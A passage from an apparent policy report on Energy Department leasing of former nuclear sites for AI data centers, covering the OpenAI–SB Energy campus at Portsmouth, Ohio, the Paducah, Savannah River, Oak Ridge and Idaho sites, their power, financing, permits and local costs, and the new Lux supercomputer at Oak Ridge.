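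The developer also has to arrange electricity, either by connecting to a utility or by building an "islanded" system, which runs without the public grid. A commercial reactor generally needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A new gas pipeline may need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and the plant may need state air permits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. DOE can help with these applications but cannot approve most of them.

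In Idaho, DOE expected development, including permits and financing, to take 6 to 18 months and construction another one to two years. The data center would then operate for at least ten years before the tenant removed it and restored the site. DOE had planned to announce its Idaho selections on December 19, 2025. By its estimates, a data center there would open between mid-2027 and mid-2029, so DOE could meet its end-of-2027 target only if nearly everything went well. Its other target, starting construction by the end of 2025, was already impossible to meet before most of the bids had arrived.

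### What developers get from federal land

The clearest benefit of DOE land is a large site with one owner. At Idaho, DOE had also done much of the ground survey and permitting work for new reactors, which could save a nuclear developer time. Oak Ridge has 500-kilovolt transmission lines nearby, and Paducah has a permit to take 30 million gallons of water a day from the Ohio River. DOE also has experience guarding sensitive facilities, although being on a federal reservation does not by itself protect a company's computers from hackers.

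A site's past power use can overstate what is available to a data center now. DOE told bidders that Paducah had an electrical capacity of 3,000 megawatts, left over from uranium enrichment. The site was using about 10 megawatts in late 2025, and DOE said it could easily be upgraded to 82 megawatts, and potentially to more than 500 for a data center. Five hundred megawatts would be about half the power of the largest private AI campuses.

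The Idaho site offered still less. DOE would not let tenants use its internal electricity network, its federal water rights or its fiber connections. A developer there would have to buy Idaho water rights on the open market and find its own power and network suppliers, much as it would on private land.

DOE also offered no construction money. Applicants could seek a federal loan separately, and doing so would not affect their chances of a lease. They would take the land "as is, where is," which at former nuclear sites can mean contaminated soil or groundwater. Another law, the U.S. Code's *Transfers of Real Property At Certain Department of Energy Facilities*, allows DOE to protect tenants at defense nuclear sites from claims over pollution the department caused, but does not require it to, so a tenant would have to negotiate for that protection.

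### The case against leasing

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the technology industry, opposes leasing federal land for private data centers. In *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land*, it argues that there is little reason to hand public land to private companies, because AI has shown no clear public benefit and nobody has settled how to supply data centers reliably with the resources they need. Its companion proposal, *No Private Data Centers on Federal Land*, would ban such leases, including those for power plants and pipelines that serve the data centers.

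Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the projects would strengthen national security, make the grid more reliable and lower energy costs. DOE could also argue that much of the land was already industrial and that the tenants would pay rent. But the largest private campuses were being built without federal land, so the national-security case depends on DOE's sites adding capacity that companies could not have built as quickly elsewhere. The law firm Perkins Coie, whose clients include potential bidders, doubted that building quickly on DOE land would be easy. It expected lease negotiations to be complex and called grid connections and transmission access the largest potential vulnerabilities for new power plants.

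The claim about energy costs is also weaker than it was under Biden's conditions. DOE can make tenants pay for the lines and substations they need, but a large new customer can still push up the price of electricity for everyone else. A tenant that brings enough new generation avoids most of that problem. Biden's order would have required the new supply by the time the data center was running, whereas DOE's invitations allowed a developer to open the data center first and add its power plants in a later phase.

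## Portsmouth, Ohio: a 10-gigawatt campus with OpenAI as tenant

The largest AI project planned for DOE land is at Portsmouth, which was not among the four sites DOE chose in July 2025. DOE is still cleaning up the site, a former uranium enrichment plant near Piketon in Pike County, southern Ohio. The Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, chose the site in 1952 for its power and water, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Route 23, Ohio* (2026), an article in an investment newsletter.

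On March 20, 2026, DOE and the Commerce Department announced that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, would build a 10-gigawatt data center at Portsmouth and 10 gigawatts of new power generation to supply it. Japan had promised to invest $550 billion in the United States under a 2025 trade deal, and $33.3 billion of that was to pay for gas plants at the site, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026). The campus had no publicly committed user until August 17, when OpenAI announced that it would be the tenant.

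### Who builds, owns and pays

| Party | Role | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| DOE | Leases out part of the land | Rent not published |
| SB Energy | Builds, owns and operates the data center | Pays for grid upgrades; $40 million for a community fund |
| OpenAI | Rents the data center | 8 IT gigawatts for 20 years; another $40 million for the fund |
| Nvidia | Supplies all the AI chips and guarantees some of OpenAI's payments | Guarantee of up to $105 billion; $1.5 billion investment in SB Energy |
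| AEP Ohio, an electric utility | Builds the transmission lines | $4.2 billion, at SB Energy's expense |
| Japan, under the trade deal | Funds the gas plants | $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts |
| A separate SoftBank affiliate | Develops the gas plants | Not yet financed |

Nvidia (2026) expects at least 10 gigawatts of generation to support 8 IT gigawatts, with the rest going to overhead. Eight IT gigawatts would be six to eight times the power of the largest private campus in November 2026, depending on which Epoch AI figure is used. The first phase, 800 megawatts in 2028, would come close to that campus in size. The other phases would follow through 2032.

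The lease consists of 17 leases, one for each planned building, according to the data-center directory Baxtel's *SB Energy*. They are "triple-net," so the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. OpenAI and Nvidia both give the term as 20 years, though Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* reported 10. OpenAI (2026) says it will start paying only when finished capacity becomes available, using its revenue and money from investors. It also made the development conditional on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Cape Fear Advisors found in SB Energy's prospectus for a planned share offering that the leases give OpenAI termination rights tied to construction milestones. OpenAI has therefore committed to renting buildings that SB Energy delivers on time, which is a weaker commitment than the headline figure of 8 gigawatts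 for 20 years suggests.

SB Energy has never run a data center. It started in 2019 as a renewable-energy developer, and in June 2026 its operating projects were about 2.2 gigawatts of solar and batteries in California and Texas, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). It has two smaller data centers under construction in Texas, also for OpenAI.

It is less clear who will own the gas plants. DOE announced in March that SB Energy would build them, but SB Energy told investors that it did not expect to own or operate them. Latitude Media reports that the US government will own them. Cape Fear Advisors says more specifically that the owner will be a joint vehicle of the Commerce Department and an entity of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state-owned lender. Under that plan, the federal government would own part of the campus's power supply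 but not its computers.

The Japanese money is also less certain than DOE's announcement implied. SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice*, a federal permitting application, states that the Commerce Department had "awarded" funding for the gas plants. The company's prospectus describes the plants only as "expected to be funded" and discloses that SB Energy has no agreement, binding or otherwise, with any government body on funding, building, owning or operating them. Both accounts could be accurate if the government is dealing with SoftBank's other affiliate. Even so, SB Energy has promised OpenAI a powered campus but does not control most of the power.

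### Federal land and private land

Most of the campus's acreage appears to be private, though news reports often place the whole campus on federal land. In its permitting notice, SB Energy put the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the DOE site. Read literally, the notice leaves no data center on DOE land, but the company was asking for help only with permits for the private land and may have left out the federal part. OpenAI describes the campus as covering both private and federal land.

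The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) gives the clearest figure for the federal part. It puts the first phase on 189 acres of the old plant, about 7 percent of the combined area. Later phases could add more. Baxtel lists the whole campus at 3,700 acres, and subtracting the private land would leave about 1,000 acres, or 27 percent, for DOE's share. These percentages measure land, not computing, since the private acreage includes gas plants as well as data centers.

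It isn't clear whether the first buildings will be on federal or private land. DOE's 189 acres suggest federal land, but Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that the federal permitting dashboard listed two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land. It also notes that another federal list used the 2,700-acre figure.

The boundary matters for oversight because DOE can include security or inspection terms when it leases out land, but it would need SB Energy's agreement or some other legal authority to apply them to buildings on the company's property. Even a strict federal lease might therefore cover only a small part of OpenAI's computers.

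### What the Energy Department receives

DOE has announced that it will receive rent and help with the cleanup, but it has not given an amount for either. The lease does not appear to be public. In its March 20 fact sheet, the Department of Energy (2026) wrote that SB Energy had committed to "paying for accelerated cleanup and remediation." Four days later, its cleanup office described the commitment as "helping fund" the work. Under the second wording, DOE would still pay part of the bill, possibly most of it. Neither side has disclosed how much SB Energy will contribute to a cleanup that has already cost DOE billions of dollars.

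DOE was even vaguer about research. It wrote in the fact sheet that the data center "could support advanced research" in fields such as fusion and quantum computing, and in its press release that the campus "could have dedicated support" for such work. DOE has not published the terms that a binding commitment would need, such as how much computing it gets, at what price and from what date. OpenAI has since contracted for the campus's entire planned capacity, about 8 IT gigawatts, and says it will use this for frontier training and its products. Any computing for DOE's scientists would probably have to come out of OpenAI's capacity.

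The published terms also set no rules for who may enter the buildings, how OpenAI must protect its model weights, or whether the government may inspect the computers or test the models. The lease itself might cover some of this. President Biden's revoked order would have required an agreement on model evaluation at a site like Portsmouth, which the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus Latest Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes as a "frontier training AI data center." OpenAI can still volunteer its models for testing by CAISI, but it could do that wherever it trained them.

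OpenAI has promised an annual public report on hiring, community spending, and water and energy use. OpenAI and Nvidia also plan to publish a technical paper on keeping very large clusters running reliably.

### Electricity bills and local taxes

A few days before the March announcement, rural Ohio residents filed a petition for a statewide vote on banning very large data centers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Electricity prices are one of the main objections to such projects. Data Center Frontier's *SoftBank's 10 GW Ohio Campus Marks a Turning Point for AI Infrastructure* reports that consumer advocates argue households should not have to subsidize power lines built mainly for data centers.

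The companies reply that the project will cover its own costs. SB Energy has promised to pay the $4.2 billion for transmission work, including a line of roughly 50 miles at 765 kilovolts, a voltage utilities use to move bulk power between regions. DOE says SB Energy and AEP Ohio will agree on a special rate under which the project pays for new plants and lines whether or not it uses the power. "We're going to generate an electron for an electron," SB Energy's co-chief executive Abhijeet Sathe told a conference in August, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026).

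The promise on transmission is fairly specific, and it answers that part of the objection if regulators hold the companies to it. The companies' answer on generation is weaker. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts to run largely on AEP's existing infrastructure in 2028, and the developer of the first gas plant plans to start operating it in phases from the third quarter of that year. If the gas plants fall behind the data center, the campus will draw more of its power from the regional grid, which serves Ohio and many other states and is already short of capacity. That could raise other customers' bills.

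DOE went further and predicted that the project would lower bills, because SB Energy would offer excess generation to the grid. But DOE's plan matches 10 gigawatts of generation with 10 gigawatts of data center capacity. The campus may have power to spare while it is filling up, or when it cuts its use in emergencies, but probably not much once it is full.

Local taxes are still under negotiation. Pike County (2026) proposed exempting each data center building from property tax for 15 years in a term sheet of November 18, which it put out for public comment. In exchange, SB Energy would pay schools and local governments $1.5 billion, including $120 million due by September 2029 even if no building were operating. It would pay the rest at about $5.4 million a year for each operating building, so the total would reach $1.5 billion only if it completed all 17. The county would receive further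 payments if SB Energy got certain sales-tax exemptions. The term sheet includes no estimate of the property tax the county would give up, so residents cannot tell from it whether $1.5 billion is a good price.

### Gas emissions, water and wetlands

Natural gas would supply nearly all the new power. A modern combined-cycle gas plant, which uses its waste heat to generate more electricity, emits roughly 0.37 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. At that rate, 9.2 gigawatts of these plants running at 80 percent of capacity would emit about 24 million metric tons a year. They would have met the clean-power condition in Biden's order only with carbon capture.

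OpenAI treats new gas generation as necessary for expansion beyond the first phase, and its August announcement set no limit on emissions. Data Center Frontier's practical case for gas is that few other sources can supply several gigawatts of steady power before 2030. That explains the choice of fuel but does not address objections to the emissions or doubts that the campus is worth them.

OpenAI has replied more directly about water. The data center will use air-cooled, closed-loop systems, which recirculate water instead of evaporating it in cooling towers. Once the systems are full, OpenAI expects the site to use about as much water as an office building with a similar number of people, which it says will be far less than the uranium plant used. Filling the systems will still take "significant initial volumes of water," according to SB Energy's prospectus. OpenAI will publish a figure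 for expected use only after the design is final. Its comparison covers only the data center, and combined-cycle gas plants often need cooling water too.

The more immediate environmental problem is wetlands. To build on the private land, SB Energy needs a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers and a water-quality certification from the state. In July, local news reported that Ohio's environmental agency had found the certification filing incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives to the plan. It had not refused certification. Federal wildlife officials are also reviewing possible harm to bats, including the northern long-eared bat.

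### Nvidia's guarantee and the charge of circular financing

Developers of a campus like this must borrow for years before they collect any rent, so lenders need confidence that the tenant will keep paying long afterward. Nvidia explains in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that frontier AI developers are growing faster than their finances can support such commitments. It therefore agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's obligations for the first 4.25 IT gigawatts, with an option to cover the other 3.75. Nvidia had considered a guarantee of roughly $250 billion before settling on $105 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (2026).

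The $105 billion is the most Nvidia could owe, and it may never pay anything. The guarantee takes effect building by building between 2028 and 2030, and the amount at risk falls as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI defaults on payments or becomes insolvent and breaks its lease, the owners can find another tenant or sell the building. Nvidia then generally makes up the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and what the owners recover. If the guaranteed value were $10 billion, for example, and a replacement lease brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payments it makes under the guarantee.

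Critics of circular financing, in which suppliers, customers and investors fund one another, worry that a supplier's money can make demand for its products look stronger than it is and that one company's failure can spread to the rest. The companies involved at Portsmouth are closely linked. Nvidia is investing in SB Energy, which will house Nvidia's chips. OpenAI is both a tenant of SB Energy and an investor in it. OpenAI also holds warrants (rights to buy SB Energy shares at a set price) worth $5.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. SB Energy has told investors that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI."

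Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected the charge. "Is this circular financing? No. OpenAI will pay the lease," he wrote on X. Nvidia also argues that another tenant could take over the space because its chips are widely used. The company has a strong commercial reason to take the risk, since it expects each generation of chips for the first 4.25 gigawatts to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue.

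Huang's answer holds as long as OpenAI can pay. The guarantee is for the case in which it can't, when OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia would be worth little. A new tenant would be hardest to find if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had fallen, since other AI companies would be cutting back too. Nvidia's guarantee makes the campus easier to finance mainly by moving some of the risk from lenders to Nvidia's shareholders. None of the disclosed terms makes DOE responsible for OpenAI's rent, but the federal government would share the risk on the gas plants if it came to own part of them.

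### Permits and construction in late 2026

Officials broke ground at the March ceremony, and DOE expected construction to begin in 2026. Steffen (2026) reported in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* that Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh was still promoting the project in Cincinnati on October 15. Satellite images from the following weeks showed cleared land near the first two building sites but no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Most of the dates below come from its review of state and federal filings.

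| Part of the project | Latest known status | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| First two data center buildings | Land cleared, no foundations by November 10 | First 800 megawatts due in 2028 |
| Army Corps permit, private land | SB Energy applied on May 27 | Federal schedule aims to finish key reviews in late December |
| State water-quality certification | Filing incomplete in July | Ohio to review further information |
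| First gas plant, 1.77 gigawatts | Before the Ohio Power Siting Board | Hearings on December 10 and January 6 |
| Second gas plant, 5 gigawatts | Pre-application stage on November 16 | Formal application |
| Third gas plant, about 3.5 gigawatts | Known only from a filing with the regional grid operator | State application |
| Gas pipeline | No application on file by November 12 | Application |
| 765-kilovolt transmission line | Settlement filed on November 3 | Siting board approval and a grid study |

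The three gas plants total about 10.3 gigawatts, more than the announced 9.2, and SB Energy has not explained the difference. The project has federal fast-track status, known as FAST-41, under which agencies coordinate their reviews and publish their deadlines, but all environmental laws still apply.

The first 800 megawatts look achievable without most of this list because they depend largely on existing power lines. The rest needs gas plants that had no financing in November and a pipeline that nobody had formally applied to build. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge that month to give up some of its reservations for power equipment, although SB Energy says it has access to enough turbines.

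SB Energy also needs money for itself. It had $138.7 million of revenue in the first half of 2026 and $430 billion of future data-center business under contract. Latitude Media reported that the company's share offering could raise $5 billion to $7 billion. The offering may slip to December or to 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. Nvidia has already paid $1.5 billion for shares and has agreed to buy another $1.5 billion worth at the offering price, but that agreement lapses if the purchase has not closed by May 15, 2027.

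## Paducah, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho: four sites compared

Portsmouth moved ahead of the four sites that the Department of Energy (DOE) had chosen in July 2025. DOE thought then that it could pick private partners for the four by the end of that year, but it did not announce the first until July 2026. By early December 2026, Paducah and Savannah River each had a developer, while DOE had turned down the proposals for Oak Ridge and had not announced a winner for Idaho. None of the four had a publicly named tenant for a large data center, so it was not publicly known whose AI models would run there.

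### Paducah: a developer and a power company, but no tenant

On July 29, 2026, DOE announced that the investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate a data center campus at the former uranium plant near Paducah, in western Kentucky. NextEra Energy, a Florida power company, would build and own 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, and upgrade existing power lines. DOE's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment at more than $100 billion, all of it private, and forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

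The Paducah campus would have a capacity of 1.8 gigawatts, of which only about 1.2 gigawatts would be for computing, according to *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026). That is roughly the size of the largest private campuses operating in November 2026. DOE expects construction to finish in 2031, while Tamborrino gives 2032 for the full build-out. DOE has not said when the first building will open. If Portsmouth keeps to its schedule, it will have several times as much computing by then.

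Buildings and power plants of this size seem unlikely to cost $100 billion by themselves, so the total probably includes chips. At the prices Nvidia expects to charge at Portsmouth, chips for 1.2 gigawatts would cost about $42 billion to $56 billion. Developers seldom order that many chips before they have a tenant, so around half of the announced investment may depend on a company that has not yet signed up.

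The federal government's commitment is also unclear. In DOE's announcement, Kentucky congressman Andy Barr thanked Energy Secretary Wright for "securing a long-term commitment from the federal government to back this project." Barr may have meant only a long lease. DOE did not explain the remark or publish the rent or the length of the lease.

DOE said that the project's generation and storage would exceed the campus's needs, and that the surplus could go to the regional grid and lower other customers' costs. But batteries only store electricity, so any lasting surplus would have to come from the gas plants. They would produce 0.2 gigawatts more than the campus could use at full load, and shutting down one large turbine for maintenance could erase that margin. The batteries could still help the grid by charging when power is plentiful and discharging when demand peaks. As at Portsmouth, most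 of any surplus would come before the campus reached full load. If the plants are combined-cycle and run at 80 percent of capacity, they would emit about 5 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year.

Two cooperatives would deliver the power, with Big Rivers Electric Power Corporation providing wholesale service and Jackson Purchase Energy Cooperative selling to the campus. If they took on costs for the campus and it then used less power than planned, their other customers could have to pay part of those costs. The Kentucky Public Service Commission must approve the power agreement. Approval was still pending when DOE announced the project, and the commission appears not to have ruled by early December. DOE cited President Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which NextEra and both cooperatives had joined a week earlier. The pledge is nonbinding, as Tamborrino notes, so other customers'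 protection depends mostly on the terms the commission approves.

The old Paducah plant closed in 2013, and DOE expects the cleanup of its 3,550-acre site to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026), an Associated Press report. The work includes treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater. A campus finished in 2031 would operate beside a nuclear cleanup for more than three decades. DOE said the developer at Portsmouth would help pay for the cleanup there, but it announced no such payment at Paducah.

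### Savannah River: negotiations with Amentum

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) announced its choice for Savannah River on July 20, nine days before the Paducah announcement, but the Savannah River project is at an earlier stage. The agency selected Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a lease that would take effect in phases. The plan is for a 1-gigawatt data center and about 2 gigawatts of generation on the site, starting with natural gas and moving to nuclear power. According to the NNSA's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026), the selection is not a final lease award, and the project still needs permits, safety and security evaluations, and other federal approvals. The agency did not name a tenant or give a cost or opening date.

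Amentum knows DOE's nuclear sites well. It is the majority partner in the company that manages the Idaho cleanup, according to the Idaho Governor's Office of Energy and Mineral Resources' *Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campus (NLIC) Request for Information (RFI) Response* (2026). That experience should help it build on guarded and possibly contaminated land, but it is less relevant to operating a large AI cluster. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reports that Amentum has brought in DC BLOX, a digital infrastructure company, as a partner. The consortium would still need a company that wants to use the computers.

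The NNSA described the power supply as "natural gas bridging to nuclear energy" but did not say how much of the 2 gigawatts each would provide. If gas plants provided all 2 gigawatts from the start, the project would have plenty of electricity to sell to the grid, but if they provided only enough for the data center, it would have no surplus until the reactors were running. The NNSA has not named a reactor design or set a date for the switch to nuclear power. Gas plants can run for 30 years or more, so without a deadline in the lease, they could power the data center for most of its life.

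The NNSA did not say which of the ten tracts it had offered would go to Amentum, so it is unknown how far the data center would be from the Savannah River National Laboratory, which is on the same 310-square-mile site. The agency's announcement did not include a role for the laboratory in the project.

### Oak Ridge: proposals received and declined

DOE offered two parcels at Oak Ridge. The Office of Science's 95 acres lay just west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Office of Environmental Management's 150 acres were at the former uranium plant, about five miles from the laboratory. Eighty-three of those 150 acres belong to the Manhattan Project National Historical Park, on the site of the K-25 complex, which enriched uranium for atomic bombs. DOE promoted both parcels at an online industry day in October 2025, and companies submitted proposals.

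In late August 2026, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (Pounds) reported that DOE was turning down the proposals for now. Ben Williams, a spokesman for the department's cleanup office in Oak Ridge, said DOE would concentrate on completing and signing the data center leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. He gave no other reason. His statement implies that DOE still had leasing work to finish at both sites, months after announcing the Portsmouth project and weeks after announcing Paducah.

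A shortage of staff could explain why the cleanup office put its own 150 acres aside, since it is also responsible for the land at Portsmouth and Paducah. It is a weaker explanation for the 95 acres beside the laboratory, because the Office of Science controlled that parcel and was not responsible for either of the favored sites. Williams listed land, water, transmission and transport routes as strengths of all three sites, and did not suggest that Oak Ridge was unsuitable. DOE does not appear to have published the bidders' names or its assessment of their proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found the bids weak or preferred the other sites.

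The Oak Ridge parcels were small, but their size alone would not rule them out. The first phase at Portsmouth uses 189 acres of DOE land, only slightly more than the larger Oak Ridge parcel, though the Portsmouth developer also has extensive private land next door.

Local opposition is another possible reason. Data centers had drawn criticism in the area for their power and water use, and Anderson and Roane counties, which contain Oak Ridge, were imposing two-year moratoriums on them. The moratoriums do not apply in the city of Oak Ridge, which has its own planning and zoning rules. Williams did not mention them, and there is no public evidence that they influenced DOE.

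Williams said DOE had not decided how it would use the land at Oak Ridge in the future or whether those uses would include large data centers. The laboratory has been expanding its data center research. In February 2026 it announced a Next Generation Data Centers Institute, whose staff will look for ways to reduce data centers' energy use and improve their cooling. A private data center proposed next to the laboratory did not win approval.

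### Idaho: no announced winner and a small reactor test

Idaho's competition was the first of the four to open, and the one in which DOE most emphasized new kinds of energy. DOE gave priority to proposals that combined data centers with new energy projects. The department's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) lists advanced nuclear reactors, enhanced geothermal systems (which pump water through hot underground rock to collect heat) and underground cold storage as examples. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE seeks data center proposals for Idaho National Lab* (2025) reports that DOE favored small reactors and microreactors. The land on offer included the tract intended for the NuScale reactor project, which its backers canceled in 2023.

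DOE planned to announce its Idaho selections in December 2025. Almost a year later, it does not appear to have named a bidder, selected a project or explained the delay. It allowed companies to apply on a rolling basis after the first deadline, so the competition may still be open. DOE's refusal to share the site's utilities could have put off some developers. Without the number of applicants, it is unclear whether DOE lacked good bids or has been slow to choose among them.

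A much smaller project in Idaho has moved faster through a different DOE program, the Reactor Pilot Program. Aalo-X, a test reactor built by the start-up Aalo Atomics, reached criticality, a sustained nuclear chain reaction, on July 4, 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Aalo targets nuclear powered AI factory*. Criticality is an early milestone, and a reactor needs much more equipment and testing before it can supply electricity reliably.

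Crusoe (2026), an AI infrastructure company, announced on July 30 that it would work with Aalo on a project they hope will be the first nuclear-powered "AI factory." Aalo plans to supply power at the Idaho site in 2027 to a Crusoe Spark, a prefabricated data center slightly larger than a shipping container, which would run Crusoe's cloud service. The companies want to find out how well nuclear power suits AI work, whose electricity demand can rise and fall sharply within seconds. A successful test would answer only part of that question, because one Spark uses far less power than a gigawatt campus. Capacity's *Can nuclear power the AI factory?* (2026) lists licensing, financing and speed as the obstacles to building at scale.

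Other reactors are planned on the laboratory's land. In March 2026 the Idaho Governor's Office of Energy and Mineral Resources counted ten advanced reactors from ten companies in the laboratory's demonstration program. One of them, Oklo's Aurora, was under construction and due to start up around 2027. Idaho cited these projects when it asked DOE to put a new nuclear campus in the state, but in December DOE moved forward with Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee as possible hosts, according to *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (Erblat and Merzbach, 2026).

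### Did being near a laboratory help?

The table compares the four sites with Portsmouth and lists the Aalo test separately from Idaho's leasing competition. Distances are approximate and measured in straight-line miles.

| Project | Land, and who would build | Tenant or user | Power source | Latest known stage | First announced date | Nearest national laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | DOE and private land; SB Energy | OpenAI | Existing grid at first, then gas | Land cleared, permits pending | 2028, first 800 MW | National Energy Technology Laboratory in West Virginia, 170 miles |
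| Paducah | DOE land; Brookfield | None named | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Developer chosen, lease unfinished in August | 2031, completion | Oak Ridge, 260 miles |
| Savannah River | DOE land; Amentum | None named | About 2 GW, gas and then nuclear | Selected for lease negotiations | None | Savannah River, on the same 310-square-mile site |
| Oak Ridge | DOE land; no developer | None | Not decided | Proposals declined | None | Oak Ridge, next to one parcel and 5 miles from the other |
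| Idaho leasing competition | DOE land; no developer announced | None | Nuclear and geothermal preferred | No selection announced | None | Idaho, on the laboratory's land |
| Idaho reactor test | DOE land; Aalo and Crusoe | Crusoe's cloud service | Aalo reactor | Reactor critical, data center planned | 2027 | Idaho, on the laboratory's land |

Being near a national laboratory does not seem to have helped any of the large projects. The two that have progressed furthest, Portsmouth and Paducah, are well over a hundred miles from the nearest laboratory. DOE turned down proposals for land beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory and has announced no winner for the Idaho laboratory's land. Five sites are too few to show that being near a laboratory hurts a project, particularly since different DOE offices ran the competitions and the sites differed in land and power supply.

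Portsmouth and Paducah are more obviously alike. Both are closed uranium plants that used a great deal of electricity, and both belong to a cleanup office that wants new uses for its land. DOE said Paducah was a good site because of its transmission capacity, water, fiber connections and available land, and did not mention scientists or supercomputers. But these similarities don't fully explain DOE's choices either. The 150 acres at Oak Ridge were also part of a former uranium plant and belonged to the same office, and DOE declined those proposals as well. It has not published a comparison of the sites that would explain the difference.

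Savannah River has the only large project still moving forward on a site with a laboratory. The NNSA did not say why it chose Amentum's proposal, and it promoted the federal land and on-site power, which the site would have even without the laboratory.

The Aalo test in Idaho is the best case for a laboratory's influence, and the benefit there was probably nuclear expertise. Idaho National Laboratory has decades of experience with reactors, and DOE had already done survey and permitting work there for new ones. When DOE chose the site in 2025, the laboratory released a statement in which its director, John Wagner, promoted its nuclear mission, size and geothermal potential but did not mention its computers. The laboratory's high-performance computing center is in Idaho Falls, tens of miles from the desert land that DOE offered to developers.

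Distance may not matter much for computing, because scientists routinely use supercomputers in other states over a network. Wherever the data center is, a laboratory needs a contract that reserves computing time for its researchers or gives its engineers access to the machines. According to Hogan Lovells, DOE has usually encouraged companies that lease land in Idaho to buy services from the laboratory's contractor under separate agreements. Those agreements would let a tenant pay for the laboratory's help but would not by themselves let the laboratory use the tenant's computers. DOE has announced no agreement of either kind for the data centers at Paducah or Savannah River.

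## New laboratory supercomputers built with Nvidia, AMD and Oracle

DOE can get AI computing more directly than by leasing out land if it installs new machines inside the laboratories and has technology companies share the cost. *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025) reports that DOE announced nine supercomputers in the last week of October 2025, five for Argonne and two each for Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. By early December 2026, the only one known to be running was Lux, at Oak Ridge, which has about 4,000 AI chips. The largest, Solstice, is supposed to have 100,000, and Argonne was still planning it in mid-2026.

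### Lux, the first to open

Lux has just over 4,000 AMD MI355X accelerators, in about 500 servers of eight chips each. Its theoretical peak is 40 exaflops at 4-bit precision, for running trained models; 20 exaflops at 8-bit, for training them; and 0.317 exaflops at 64-bit, for simulation. These figures come from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs the laboratory's largest computers.

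Each chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, so a server of eight has about 2.3 terabytes. That is enough to hold a model with two trillion parameters at 8 bits per parameter, with a little room to spare. Researchers can therefore run most openly available models on a single server.

Lux entered the TOP500 list in November 2026 at number 14, with a measured 64-bit speed of 0.221 exaflops. El Capitan is about eight times as fast on the same test. Lux compares better in AI arithmetic. AI chips usually run about half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, so Lux should reach roughly 10 exaflops at 16 bits. Frontier's 16-bit peak is 14.4 exaflops, but it has more than nine times as many chips. Private machines are far ahead of both. By Epoch AI's method, Lux is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, less than 1 percent of Colossus 2.

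Lux's main advantage over rented chips may be that it shares a file system of more than 600 petabytes with Frontier. A team can run a simulation on Frontier and then train a model on the results with Lux, without moving the data to another site. Lux also has the same security controls as Frontier, which allow work with export-controlled data. OLCF plans to add stricter controls for military technical data and health records.

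### A late start, without Oracle

When the Department of Energy (2025) announced Lux on October 27, 2025, it expected to deploy the machine in early 2026 and credited a new partnership model for the "record speeds" of deployment. Lux was still under construction the following summer, when StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* and StorageNewsletter's *AMD AAI 2026* (2026), published on July 28, both gave October 2026 as the expected start for funded projects. On November 20, Amir's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) reported that the machine was live.

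If "early 2026" meant the first quarter, Lux opened more than seven months late. It still took only about 13 months from announcement to opening, while Frontier took about four years from the request for bids to its first TOP500 listing. This comparison overstates the partnership model's speed advantage, because AMD was already selling the MI355X when DOE announced Lux, while Frontier needed chips that did not yet exist.

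Oracle left the Lux project. OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) describes Lux as a system that would "leverage the Oracle Cloud Infrastructure," and AMD listed Oracle among the companies developing it. Glenn Lockwood, the former DOE laboratory employee who criticized FASST, observed in his public notes on large supercomputers that all references to Oracle "were quietly dropped around early 2026." There is no public explanation, so it is unclear whether Oracle's departure delayed the machine.

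The change affected who controls Lux. Lockwood had understood the original plan to be an Oracle "dedicated region," in which Oracle installs its cloud service in a customer's building and manages it there. OLCF now operates Lux for DOE, as it does Frontier.

### How a partnership machine works

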